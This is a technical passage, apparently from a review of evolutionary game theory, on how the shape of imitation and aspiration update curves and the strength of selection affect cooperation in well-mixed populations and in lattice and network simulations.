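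Wu and Zhou suggest another way to break the symmetry: letting players use a different update function for each strategy. The second lemma then fails, because one strategy can be more abundant even if all payoffs are equal. If players leave A with the Fermi function's probability of 1/2 and leave B with the reluctant players' probability of 1/11, the abundance of A is only 15% at β = 0. The intercepts then determine which strategy is more common under weak selection, and payoffs add only a small correction.

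## Stronger selection: where the whole curve counts

Weak selection keeps every player close to the point where the compared payoffs are equal, so the curve's slope and height there are enough to determine the strength of selection. As β grows, the scaled difference u moves away from zero, and players use parts of the curve that the ratio g'(0)/g(0) does not describe. For imitators, the copying log-odds L(u) replace this ratio. For aspiring players, the curve's steepness matters at the point set by their own satisfaction, so the aspiration level, which drops out under weak selection, matters again.

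### Curves that match at zero

Suppose we stretch the error-function curve until its slope at zero equals that of the Fermi function. The result is g(u) = (1 + erf(√π·u/4))/2, with an intercept of 1/2 and a slope of 1/4. The two curves never differ by more than 0.018, and on a graph they are hard to tell apart. We can match the linear curve and the reluctant players' curve in the same way, by rescaling u until the ratio is 1/2. The copying log-odds are then:

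| u | Fermi | Error function | Linear | Reluctant players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.47 | infinite | 2.90 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.37 | infinite | 5.29 |

The curves agree to second order in β, so the differences at u = 1 are small. At u = 6, copies of the better strategy outnumber copies of the worse by about 400 to 1 under the Fermi function and by about 11,800 to 1 under the error function. The linear curve reaches 1 at u = 2, and beyond that point nobody copies a worse strategy.

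The gap comes from the lower tail. At u = −6, a Fermi player copies a worse-off role model with probability 0.0025, and an error-function player does so with probability 0.000085. The log-odds depend on the ratio of these probabilities, which is 29. This ratio grows as u becomes more negative, because the Fermi tail shrinks like exp(−|u|) and the error-function tail roughly like exp(−πu²/16).

The shape of the curve matters more for a disfavoured newcomer than for a favoured one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2 and N = 20, a lone defector among cooperators takes over with probability 66.9% under the Fermi function at β = 1 and 67.7% under the matched error function. At β = 3 the probabilities are 96.4% and 98.1%. A favoured newcomer mostly has to survive its first few steps, and it is likely to do so under any reasonable curve. A lone cooperator is at a disadvantage in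 all 19 mixed states, so small differences in the log-odds add up. Its chance of taking over at β = 1 is one in 2.0 billion under the Fermi function and one in 3.1 billion under the error function.

The shape of the curve also matters when payoffs fluctuate. Suppose the role model is ahead by 4 points half the time and behind by 2 the other half, an average lead of 1 point. At β = 1, a Fermi player copies with probability 0.98 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The average is 0.55, compared with 0.73 for a steady lead of 1 point. Fluctuations weaken selection here because the curve is nearly flat at the top. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) traces the effects of a fluctuating environment to two sources, a non-linear update rule and a non-linear map from payoff to fitness. In the games studied there, an equation derived for weak selection still gave a decent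 approximation under strong selection. The number of equilibrium points stayed the same as selection grew, and the points moved little.

### When the order of strategies changes

In a game with two players and two strategies, the same strategy is more likely to take over under any increasing curve and at any β. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) showed that this is no longer guaranteed when a third player or a third strategy is added.

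For the third player, when random choices are very rare, the sign of the sum of L(βΔ_i) over all mixed states determines which strategy is more common. For the Fermi function, L is a straight line, so the sum is β times the sum of the payoff gaps and its sign does not depend on β. For any other curve, large gaps may count for more or less than in proportion to their size.

Suppose groups of three play a game in which an A-player gains 1 point if at least one co-player also uses A and loses 1.8 points if neither does, while a B-player always gets 0. In a population of 100, the payoff gaps between A and B add up to +5.7, so the Fermi function favours A at every β. The matched error function also favours A at small β. But its log-odds grow roughly with the square of the gap, and the largest gaps in this game are the losses of rare A-players, so B overtakes A near β = 3.9. At β = 6, the population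 is almost always all A under the Fermi function and almost always all B under the error function.

The reversal is real, but far too slow to observe. At β = 4, a lone newcomer of either kind takes over this population with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, so B is more common only over an extremely long run. The slowness extends beyond this example. Wu, García and colleagues note that the order can change when the products of copying probabilities for both directions of takeover go to zero as β grows, which means that each strategy has to get through states in which it is behind.

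A third strategy is more troublesome, because then the order can change at moderate β and under the Fermi function too. Suppose A earns 1 point against B and 1 against C, B earns 10 against C, and every other payoff is zero. Under weak selection a strategy's share depends on the sum of its advantages over all rivals. A has 1 + 1 = 2, B has 10 − 1 = 9 and C has −11, so B comes first. Under strong selection the population moves to whichever strategy wins each pairwise contest, and A beats both of the others. With 100 players, Fermi imitation and very rare random choices, the shares are:

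| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45% | 51% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 40% | 2% |

The order changes near β = 0.013, where N times β is only slightly above 1 and both strategies still take over regularly.

Wu, García and colleagues also proved that the ranking of strategies can change at intermediate selection even when it is the same at both extremes. For any strictly increasing, twice differentiable curve, any chosen β and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies are equally common at β = 0 and as β goes to infinity, but at least two of them swap ranks at the chosen β. They also examined a published model of a public goods game with punishment, in which contributions within groups of five are multiplied by 3. Under weak selection, players who contribute and punish free-riders are the most common. At moderate selection defectors overtake them,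 whether fitness is an exponential or a linear function of payoff.

To see how common such changes are, they drew random payoffs for thousands of games and followed each game under Fermi imitation as β rose. The order changed at least once in more than a quarter of the games with three strategies, more than half of those with four, and nearly all of those with eight. These counts include changes at any β up to the largest the computer could handle without overflow, so they are weak evidence of how often the order changes at a β that people or animals might have. Wang and Durrett revisited the question in 2018 under the same title, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, and let β shrink as c/N while N grows. With that scaling, the order in the game above changes at a c of roughly 1.3. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) reports a similar "crossing intensity"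 for cooperators and defectors when players may also stay out of the game.

### Rules that agree at every selection intensity

If the whole curve matters, one would like to know which models are still interchangeable. Wu and colleagues answered this for takeover probabilities in their 2014 comparison of imitation with reproduction, where the only matching pair of a payoff-difference rule and a fitness function is a curve with straight log-odds and exponential fitness. The proof uses the simplest games. If A always earns x and B always earns y (both already multiplied by β), the chance of takeover depends on a single ratio, so the two processes agree only if

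f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x)

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between x and y, so the ratio of two fitnesses must too. An increasing fitness function with this property is exponential.

They also found a way around the restriction, which is to let the probability of imitation depend on both payoffs instead of just their difference. Every fitness function f then has a matching imitation rule, in which a player copies the role model with probability f(role model)/(f(own) + f(role model)). With f = 1 + βπ and β = 1, a player who earns 0 copies one who earns 1 with probability 0.67, while a player who earns 3 copies one who earns 4 with probability 0.56, so the same one-point difference has less effect when both payoffs are higher.

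The two processes can give equal chances of takeover and still move differently. Suppose A is ahead by βΔ = 1 in every state. Under Fermi imitation, the average push towards A, relative to the number of mixed pairs, is 0.46 whatever the mix. Under exponential fitness it is 1.72 when A is rare and 0.63 when A is common, because reproduction depends on fitness relative to the population average, which rises as A spreads. Wu and colleagues show that no choice of f and g can make these pushes equal for all games.

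*Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) derives the exponential from general requirements, without reference to imitation. The map from payoff to fecundity (the propensity to reproduce) must be non-negative, non-decreasing and continuous, selection intensity must simply multiply payoffs, and giving every competitor the same bonus must leave the competition unchanged. Up to a rescaling of β, only exp(βπ) satisfies all five. The last requirement is the main reason the map must be exponential. Under the linear map 1 + π, payoffs of 3 and 4 give fecundities in the ratio 4 to 5, and a bonus of 10 points for both changes the ratio to 14 to 15. Whether that is a flaw depends on what one wants to model, since a bonus may well make real competitors care less about small differences.

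The same work shows that the success of cooperation can rise and fall repeatedly as β increases, which is a reason not to interpolate between weak and strong selection. In Birth-death updating, a player reproduces with a probability that depends on its fecundity compared with everyone else's, and the offspring then replaces a neighbour. McAvoy and colleagues found structured populations in which an intermediate β supports cooperation under this rule, which researchers had generally believed impossible. Cooperation succeeds there because there is enough noise for a few cooperators to get established and enough selection for them to then spread.

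Some conclusions hold at every β. *The Cooperation Ceiling*, the 2026 analysis whose cap of one half on cooperation came up with the public goods game, applies to the class of rules it calls "purely extrinsic". A rule qualifies if switching depends only on the payoffs in the current state, if a role model's higher payoff makes switching to its strategy more likely and other players' higher payoffs never do, and if the rule has no built-in preference for either strategy. Fermi imitation and the Moran process both qualify. Aspiration updating and comparing one's payoff with what the other strategy would have earned do not, because neither uses role models' payoffs. These rules are "purely intrinsic".

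The argument for the cap does not require β to be small or the curve to have a particular shape. This does not conflict with the changes of order in two-strategy games, because the cap covers only games in which defectors are always ahead, while those changes arise where the payoff gap changes sign. If one strategy is always ahead, any increasing curve gives the same winner, so the shape of the curve can decide the winner only when each strategy is ahead in some states and behind in others.

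### Where aspiring players sit on the curve

Under aspiration updating, adding the same bonus to every player's payoff has the same effect as lowering the aspiration level e by that amount, and beyond weak selection this changes the outcome. Requiring that a common bonus change nothing would therefore rule out aspiration updating.

We can see how in the simplest possible case, where A always pays 1 point and B always pays nothing. The balance for a single player gives the share of time p with A:

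p/(1 − p) = g(βe) / g(β(e − 1))

With the Fermi function this gives:

| Aspiration level e | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.501 | 0.516 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

The aspiration level makes no visible difference in the first column but a large one in the last. At β = 10, a player who aspires to 5 points is so dissatisfied with either strategy that they switch at almost every opportunity. A player who aspires to only −5 points rarely switches. At β = 1, this player leaves B with probability 0.0067 and A with probability 0.0025, so they are 2.7 times as likely to leave B.

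These numbers depend on the proportional steepness of the curve, g'(u)/g(u), at the player's value of u. A payoff gap Δ changes ln(p/(1 − p)) by about βΔ times this steepness. For the Fermi function, the steepness equals 1 − g(u), so it is close to 1 for satisfied players, 1/2 for players whose payoff matches their aspiration, and close to 0 for very dissatisfied players. Players with very low aspirations end up using A as often as logit players with the same β, while those with aspirations midway between the two payoffs behave like logit players with half that β.

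This is consistent with the weak-selection result that e does not matter, because the input to the curve is β(e − π). If e is fixed and β goes to zero, every player moves to the middle of the curve, where the steepness is g'(0)/g(0). With fixed payoffs, the aspiration level first appears in the next term in β, which for the Fermi function is −β²Δ(e − π̄)/16, where π̄ is the midpoint of the two payoffs. Du and colleagues also found that e enters the distribution of strategies only at higher orders of β. As a rule of thumb, the steepness stays within 10% of 1/2 as long as β(e − π) is between −0.2 and 0.2. For a player whose aspiration is 5 points away from their payoff, this means a β below 0.04.

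The shifted Fermi function, 1/(1 + exp(s − β(e − π))), is the ordinary Fermi function with the aspiration level lowered by s/β. The reluctant players, with s = ln 10, therefore behave exactly like Fermi players whose aspiration level is 2.3 points lower at β = 1 and 230 points lower at β = 0.01. Because this reduction grows as β shrinks, the reluctant players keep their ratio of 10/11, the Fermi function's proportional steepness at u = −ln 10, under weak selection.

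Other curves have a different steepness away from zero, so the matched curves part company here as well. In the same example at β = 1 the share of time with A is:

| Aspiration level e | Fermi | Error function, matched | Reluctant players, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.730 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.563 |

With an aspiration midway between the payoffs, the curves agree to within 0.001, since the two payoffs are equally far from zero on opposite sides and only L(0.5) matters. The curves disagree widely for satisfied players. The error function's steepness keeps increasing down its tail, so players satisfied with both payoffs still distinguish sharply between them. Fitting β to the behaviour of satisfied players would therefore give quite different values depending on the curve. Mixing the curves within a population is less of a problem,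 at least in public goods games, where Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted average of single-curve populations still describes a mixed one beyond weak selection.

### Populations that settle, jump or get stuck

In a game, payoffs depend on how many others use each strategy, so players' satisfaction changes as the population does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, when a share x of a large population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1 + 2x and a defector 2 + 2x. Suppose selection is so strong that players switch if and only if they are dissatisfied, and let the aspiration level e be 2.5.

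If fewer than a quarter cooperate, everyone is dissatisfied and switches, which pushes x up towards one half. Between a quarter and three quarters, defectors are satisfied and cooperators are not, so only cooperators switch and x falls. The population settles at 25% cooperators unless it starts above 75%, where everyone is satisfied and x never changes.

The resting point moves with the aspiration level. It is zero for e between 1 and 2, then (e − 2)/2 up to e = 3, and one half above that, when cooperators can never be satisfied. If e is below 1, everybody is content in every state and the population stays wherever it starts. With the Fermi function and finite β, the balance of switches in a large population gives these shares of cooperators:

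| Aspiration level e | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 48.8% | 39% | 27% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 48% | 50% |

The first-order formula, 1/2 − β/8, is accurate in the first column, misses the differences between rows in the second, and gives a negative share in the third.

Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, analyzed aspiration-driven players in all two-player games with two strategies. They divided each payoff's distance from the aspiration level by the largest such distance for that strategy, and called the remaining noise a temperature. Two combinations of payoffs and aspiration are then enough to describe the dynamics, and changing the aspiration has the same effect as changing the game. They checked the theory with simulations of 10,000 players.

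At zero temperature they found the resting points and trapped states described above, plus cases with several possible outcomes. Suppose players earn 1 point for matching, lose 2 for not matching, and aspire to 0. If fewer than a third use A, B-players are satisfied and A-players are not, so A disappears. If more than two thirds use A, B disappears. In between, everyone is dissatisfied and the population moves to an even split. With a little noise, all three outcomes remain but shift slightly. As the temperature rises, the two outer outcomes move towards the middle and abruptly disappear at about 0.18 (a β of about 2.8 with these payoffs). A population that had settled at slightly under 20% A then jumps to 50%.

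Noise removes the traps in principle, since every switch has some probability, but escape can take very long. In the table above, with e = 1.5 and β = 10, a population in which everyone cooperates should eventually fall to 0.6% cooperators, but each cooperator switches with a probability of only one in three million per update. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found the same slow escape in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 1, −1/2, 3/2 and 0. At a temperature of 0.02, the share of cooperators after 200 rounds of updating still depended on where the population had started. After about 100,000 rounds, it had dropped to a lower level that was independent of the start and rose with the aspiration level. They point out that 200 rounds is closer to the length of an experiment. For strong selection, the long-run average abundance may therefore be the wrong quantity to compare with data, even though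 its formula remains exact.

Li and Guan (2022), in *Aspiration-driven strategy evolutionary dynamics under strong selection*, derived results for any β and also found a sudden change, with cooperation dropping sharply once the ratio of its cost to its benefit passes a critical value. This critical value is lower when aspirations are higher, as one would expect from satisfaction. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of ρ, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 − ρ, so cooperators can be satisfied only while ρ is below 1 − e, where e is the aspiration level.

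They also report considerably more cooperation under strong selection than under weak selection, which the table above does not reproduce. One possible reason is that players in the table's model earn their average payoff against the whole population. If players meet only a few partners, a group of satisfied cooperators can hold together while dissatisfied defectors around them keep switching.

Du and colleagues were more optimistic about the weak-selection condition. From numerical work on three group games, all with an aspiration level of 1, they concluded that it remains a reliable guide to which strategy is more abundant under strong selection. A short argument supports this conclusion for large populations that start evenly mixed. When half the population plays A, A gains players whenever B-players switch more readily than A-players, which happens exactly when A earns more than B at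 that share. This is the weak-selection condition, and it does not depend on β, e or the shape of the curve, as long as the curve is increasing. If the condition holds, the share of A can never fall back through one half.

The condition does not cover a population that starts elsewhere, which may settle or get trapped on the other side. It also does not determine how much the favoured strategy wins by. In the linear public goods game, defection is favoured whenever the multiplier is below the group size. But with very high aspirations the share of cooperators stays at one half for any β, and with very low aspirations and strong selection it falls almost to zero.

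## Computer simulations on lattices and networks

In a well-mixed population, the number of A-players describes the whole state, so exact formulas exist for every β. On a network, the positions of the A-players also matter. A network of 100 players has 2^100 possible states, far too many for an exact calculation, and the theorems that avoid this problem hold only for weak selection. For stronger selection, researchers mostly run simulations. They can simulate any β, update function and network, but each result covers only the settings they ran, and explaining it takes separate work.

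### How a simulation runs

The standard game on lattices is a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 1, b = d = 0 and c between 1 and 2. A cooperator earns 1 point from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earns c points, and neither earns anything from a defecting neighbour. The payoff c is the temptation to defect, which most physics papers call b.

*Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) places players on square lattices of 400 × 400 to 2,000 × 2,000 sites, with opposite edges joined so that every player has four neighbours. A typical run starts with cooperators and defectors placed at random. The program then repeats pairwise comparison between random neighbours, using the Fermi function and each player's total payoff from its four games. In one time step, each player gets on average one chance to switch.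 Once the population has settled, the program averages the share of cooperators over many more steps. Further runs raise c until the cooperators die out. The value of c at which this happens, the critical temptation, is the usual measure of how well a network supports cooperation.

Simulation results depend on population size and running time. The mixtures of strategies that researchers measure are not permanent, and in a small population the cooperators may die out by chance before the run ends. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, used up to 4 million players and a million time steps near the critical temptation.

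Runs that are too short can also mislead. Hauert (2002) concluded that lattices affect cooperation in much the same way under almost any update rule, based on simulations of 51 × 51 players over 48 time steps. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle, and their longer runs contradicted Hauert's conclusion.

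### Noise, near-ties and triangles

In the original lattice simulations by Szabó and Tőke, players also played against themselves, which gave every cooperator an extra point. With this bonus, cooperators survived up to c = 1.8472 at K = 0.1 and up to c = 1.6644 at K = 0.5, so less noise seemed to help them. Without it, cooperators do far worse. *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Perc and Wang, 2010) used a game with c = 1 + r and b = −r, where r is the cost of cooperating divided by its net benefit. On a square lattice at K = 0.1, cooperators died out at r = 0.022.

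Szabó and colleagues left out self-play and varied K systematically. On the square lattice, the critical temptation is highest at about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as K goes to zero or to infinity. The fall at large K agrees with the weak-selection result that pairwise comparison never supports cooperation on a network. The fall at small K has a different cause, visible in individual payoffs.

Suppose c is 1.02, and a cooperator and a defector are neighbours. If each has two cooperating neighbours, the cooperator earns 2 points and the defector 2.04, which is nearly a tie. If the cooperator has three, it earns 3 points and is far ahead. The Fermi rule then gives these copying probabilities:

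| Noise K | Cooperator with 2 points copies defector with 2.04 | Defector with 2.04 points copies cooperator with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

At very low noise, the defector wins every near-tie, however small its lead. At K = 0.32, near-ties are decided almost at random, but a one-point lead still decides most comparisons. At K = 3, even a one-point lead has little effect. Intermediate noise therefore removes most of the defectors' advantage, which comes from small leads, while preserving most of the cooperators' advantage, which comes from larger ones.

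At exactly zero noise, only the order of the payoffs matters. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour has at most three cooperating neighbours, so for a temptation c between 1 and 2 the order changes only at c = 3/2, where a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns as much as a cooperator with three. All temptations between 1 and 3/2 therefore give the same dynamics. On any network where everybody has four neighbours, the critical temptation at zero noise can only be 1, 3/2 or 2. On the square lattice it is 1.

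In the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, each player has four neighbours, two in each of the two triangles it belongs to. Szabó and colleagues found that the critical temptation on this lattice is highest at zero noise, where it is 3/2, and falls steadily as the noise K rises.

Vukov and colleagues explain how cooperators spread there. When a single triangle of cooperators is surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns 2 points and each adjacent defector earns c, so sooner or later one of these defectors copies a cooperator. The new cooperator earns only 1 point and may soon switch back. Until it does, the cooperator it copied earns 3 points, while the third player in their shared triangle, still a defector, earns 2c. If c is below 3/2, this defector will probably copy the cooperator too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. The square lattice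 has no triangles, so cooperators cannot spread this way on it.

Triangles alone are not enough for cooperation to survive at zero noise. Szabó and colleagues also simulated a lattice made of groups of four fully linked players, with each player linked to one player in another group. It has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but they do not connect across groups, and the results were almost the same as on the square lattice. They conjectured that cooperation survives at zero noise if overlapping triangles span the whole network. Several other lattices fit this pattern, including the square lattice with eight neighbours. One exception is a line of players linked to their nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The conjecture is based on simulated examples, and nobody has derived it from the update rule.

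The value of K can also change which network supports cooperation best. Vukov and colleagues compared two kinds of random networks with the square and kagome lattices, again with four neighbours per player. On random networks with hardly any triangles, the critical temptation was highest at about K = 0.37. On random networks of corner-sharing triangles, it fell steadily as K increased. Of the four networks, the random network of triangles supported cooperation best at low K, and the random network with hardly any triangles supported it best above about K = 0.4.

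Simulations have also corrected approximate theories. A common shortcut, the pair approximation, tracks only how often neighbours have the same strategy. For the square lattice it predicts a critical temptation of 2 in the limit of zero noise, while the simulated value is 1. Szabó and colleagues needed blocks of at least 2 × 2 players to get the right limit. On the random network without triangles, the approximation needed clusters of 11 players.

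The noise level K affects the critical temptation, at which cooperators disappear, more than it affects how their share declines near that point. Szabó and Tőke found that the share shrinks as a power of the distance to the critical temptation, with an exponent of 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5. Both exponents agree, within the margin of error, with the value of about 0.58 for directed percolation, a standard model of spreading processes in physics. Szabó and Tőke expect the same behaviour for many other random update rules on lattices. On the random networks of Vukov and colleagues, the share falls linearly instead.

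*Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) examines populations in which players' noise levels, K, evolve along with their strategies. The level that prevails is closely related to the one that maximizes cooperation when all players share the same K, and this also holds on the kagome lattice.

### The curve or the choice of role model

Update rules differ in how the copying probability depends on payoffs, and also in whom a player compares itself with.

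| Rule | Whom the player compares with | When the player switches |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | one random neighbour | S-shaped curve, probability 1/2 for an equal |
| Fermi at zero noise | one random neighbour | always if the neighbour earns more |
| Proportional imitation | one random neighbour | never for an equal, then more often as the lead grows |
| Copy the best | all neighbours | always if the best one earns more |
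| Moran-like | all neighbours and itself | picks one with probability proportional to payoff |
| Best response | nobody, only its own options | with a fixed probability if the other option pays more |

Roca and colleagues compared most of these rules on the same games and networks. They set a = 1 and d = 0 and varied b from −1 to 1 and c from 0 to 2, which gave 1,681 games. For each game they averaged 100 runs with 10,000 players. They used lattices where each player had four, six or eight neighbours, and random networks with the same numbers of neighbours to isolate the effect of the lattice structure.

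On the lattice with eight neighbours, the Fermi rule with β = 10 gave results much like those of proportional imitation. Under both rules the lattice helps cooperation in coordination games and hinders it in snowdrift games, where the rarer strategy earns more. In most Prisoner's Dilemmas it makes almost no difference. Although the two curves look quite different, at β = 10 a lead of one point makes a Fermi player 22,000 times as likely to copy the better player as the worse, so both rules nearly always move players in the same direction. Reducing β to 1 and then to 0.1 weakened the lattice's effect each time.

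These results seem to conflict with those of Szabó and colleagues, who found cooperation on some lattices at low noise. Szabó's game has b = 0, on the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. Most of the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Roca and colleagues studied have a clearly negative b, so a cooperator loses points against every defecting neighbour.

Copying the best was the only rule that clearly promoted cooperation across many Prisoner's Dilemmas. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 5 + 3b, while a defector on the border earns 3c. If c − b is below 5/3, all the defectors along the border switch together, and the border stays straight as it advances. If players instead compare themselves with one random neighbour, some switch and others do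 not, so the border becomes ragged and many defectors end up with more cooperators to exploit.

Martin Nowak and Robert May reported in 1992 that a lattice helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that it often hurts them in the snowdrift game. The studies also used different update rules. Nowak and May's players copied the best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli's used proportional imitation. Many readers nevertheless attributed the difference in results to the games. Roca and colleagues resolved the contradiction by running both games under both rules. In each case, the lattice helped cooperators at low temptation and hurt them at high temptation. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review by the same three researchers, the switch from helping to hurting came at about c = 1.7 for copying the best and c = 1.15 for proportional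 imitation.

Copying the best differs from the Fermi rule in both the curve and the choice of role model. Perc and Wang changed only how players chose a role model. All players used the Fermi curve with K = 0.1, but some picked a role model with probability proportional to exp(u × payoff) instead of at random. At u = 1, a neighbour whose payoff is 2 points higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be picked. When about half the players chose this way, the critical value of r rose 14-fold, from 0.022 to 0.31.

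The choice of role model also changed the effect of noise. At u = 0.25, the best K was about 0.38 if few players were choosy, as expected on a square lattice. If all players were choosy, the critical r rose steadily with K and levelled off above K = 4. This happens because, in the limit of large K, the final decision to copy becomes a coin toss and payoffs matter only through the choice of role model. The process is then death-birth updating at half speed, which can support cooperation even under weak selection.

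Looking at all neighbours does not help cooperators if players only mildly prefer to copy the best. Under the Moran-like rule, a neighbour with 6 points is at most 1.5 times as likely to be copied as one with 4, and Roca and colleagues found that the lattice had less effect than under proportional imitation. Under best response, players copy no one, and according to their review, almost all network effects disappear, with the main exception being coordination games on regular lattices.

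Mixing two update rules can produce more cooperation than either rule alone. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) let players copy the best neighbour most of the time and otherwise use proportional imitation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = −0.7 and c = 1.1, either rule alone led to full defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation. Since c − b is 1.8, a straight border between cooperators and defectors cannot advance when everybody copies the best. Occasional proportional imitation puts kinks in the border, and cooperators can advance from these kinks if 2c − b is below 3, as it is here (2.9). Even copying a random neighbour worked as the second rule, as long as players used it rarely.

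### Total and average payoffs

On a lattice, using total instead of average payoffs changes only the scale of β, as it does in a well-mixed population. On a network where some players have many more neighbours than others, it changes more. If player x considers copying player y, and they have k_x and k_y neighbours and average payoffs π̄_x and π̄_y, the difference between their totals is

k_x(π̄_y − π̄_x) + (k_y − k_x)π̄_y

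The first term is the difference between the average payoffs multiplied by the number of neighbours, so well-connected players are under stronger selection. The second term gives an advantage to players who play more games. If a hub with 100 neighbours and a player with four both average 0.5 points per game, their totals are 50 and 2. At K = 0.1 this gives u = 480, so the player with four neighbours is practically certain to copy the hub, whatever the hub's strategy. With average payoffs, the probability would be 1/2. Adding 1 point to the payoff from every game, which does not affect Fermi imitation in a well-mixed population, widens the gap between the totals by another 96 points.

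Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from total to average payoffs on networks with a few very well-connected hubs. Cooperators dominated for every temptation between 1 and 2 with total payoffs, but were almost extinct above 1.2 with average payoffs, much as on regular networks. The model used proportional imitation, with the payoff difference divided by the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours. Under this rule, total and average payoffs give the same copying probability when both players have equally many neighbours, so the difference in results must come from comparisons between players with unequal numbers of neighbours.

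Such comparisons favour cooperators because a hub's neighbours copy it. A defecting hub therefore soon has only defectors to play with and earns little, while a cooperating hub becomes richer. In one run at c = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 steps, and the share of cooperators then rose sharply. A small weight on the totals was enough to keep cooperators on most of the hubs. The flow of strategies reversed only with pure averages, when players with few neighbours became the ones others copied.

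*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) reports much more cooperation with total payoffs than with average payoffs across a large part of the Prisoner's Dilemma parameter range. A payoff scheme between the two gave results in between. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) shows that the difference in cooperation narrows as the average number of neighbours grows, because cooperation falls under total payoffs and rises under average payoffs.

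### Aspiration on a lattice

The network affects which strategy aspiration updating favours under strong selection, but not under weak selection. Suppose players on a square lattice, each with four neighbours, switch strategies if and only if their total payoff is below an aspiration of 2, in the game with a = 1 and b = d = 0. In a 2 × 2 block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns at least 2 points, so the block lasts forever, whatever surrounds it. In a large well-mixed population, the same aspiration is half a point per game, and four cooperators among defectors would all earn less than that and switch.

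Many simulations combine aspiration with imitation, so that players copy others only when dissatisfied. In one example, *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), cooperation did best at intermediate aspiration levels and also did well from unfavourable starting conditions. Chen and Wang reported in 2008 that a suitable aspiration level promotes cooperation on a small-world network, a lattice with some long-distance links.

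Intermediate aspiration levels work best, and the extremes suggest why. If aspirations are so low that everybody is satisfied, nobody learns and the population doesn't change. If they are so high that nobody is satisfied, the rule is ordinary imitation. At intermediate levels, cooperators inside a cluster earn 1 point per neighbour and keep their strategy, while defectors surrounded by defectors earn nothing and look for someone to copy. Aspiration thus keeps clustered cooperators from copying defectors who earn only slightly more.

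Perc and Wang also use the word aspiration, but for a parameter u that sets how strongly players prefer role models with higher payoffs. Their players have no payoff target and consider copying someone whatever their own payoff. When players passed on their value of u together with their strategy, one intermediate value soon spread to the whole population.

### What a single value of K leaves out

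Many studies fix K at one value, often 0.1. Pereda and Muller (2026), in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, fix K and use total payoffs. In their model, cooperators who feel watched by vigilant others offer defectors a smaller temptation, and they ask how far this vigilance should reach. On sparse random networks, extending vigilance from direct neighbours to neighbours' neighbours raised the critical temptation by about 36%.

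They also compared the Fermi rule with proportional imitation in the version where only direct neighbours watch. The overall patterns agreed, and the share of cooperators differed on average by 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the network. Near the temptation at which cooperation collapses, the difference reached 0.86. On dense networks with hubs, the Fermi rule gave more cooperation at low temptation and less at high temptation. They did not repeat the comparison for longer-range vigilance, so the 36% has been shown only for the Fermi rule. They did check that their conclusions do not depend on their choice of K.

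When players compare total payoffs, a fixed K makes selection stronger on networks where players have more neighbours. Pereda and Muller's networks have an average of 4 or 16 neighbours per player. For two players who both have the average number of neighbours, K = 0.1 with total payoffs corresponds to β = 40 with average payoffs on the sparse networks and β = 160 on the dense ones. Comparisons between the sparse and dense networks therefore also include a fourfold difference in selection intensity.

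Their results also show that an average over runs can hide how individual runs end. At one setting on a dense network with hubs, 57.5% of 200 runs ended with more than 80% cooperators and 41.5% with fewer than 20%, so almost no run ended near the average.

Testing several rules is a better safeguard if they differ in the respects that affect the outcome. Dilisante, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2026), in *When one protocol fits none*, treat ways of routing data packets through a network as competing strategies. They found that evolution delays congestion, compared with always taking the shortest path, under three update rules. The rules were growth in proportion to average success across the whole network, a Moran-like choice among neighbours, and the Fermi rule at zero noise. These rules cover different choices of role model, but none is a pairwise comparison with moderate noise. On the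 square lattice, simulations using the Fermi rule at zero noise would have missed the cooperation that appears at K = 0.32.

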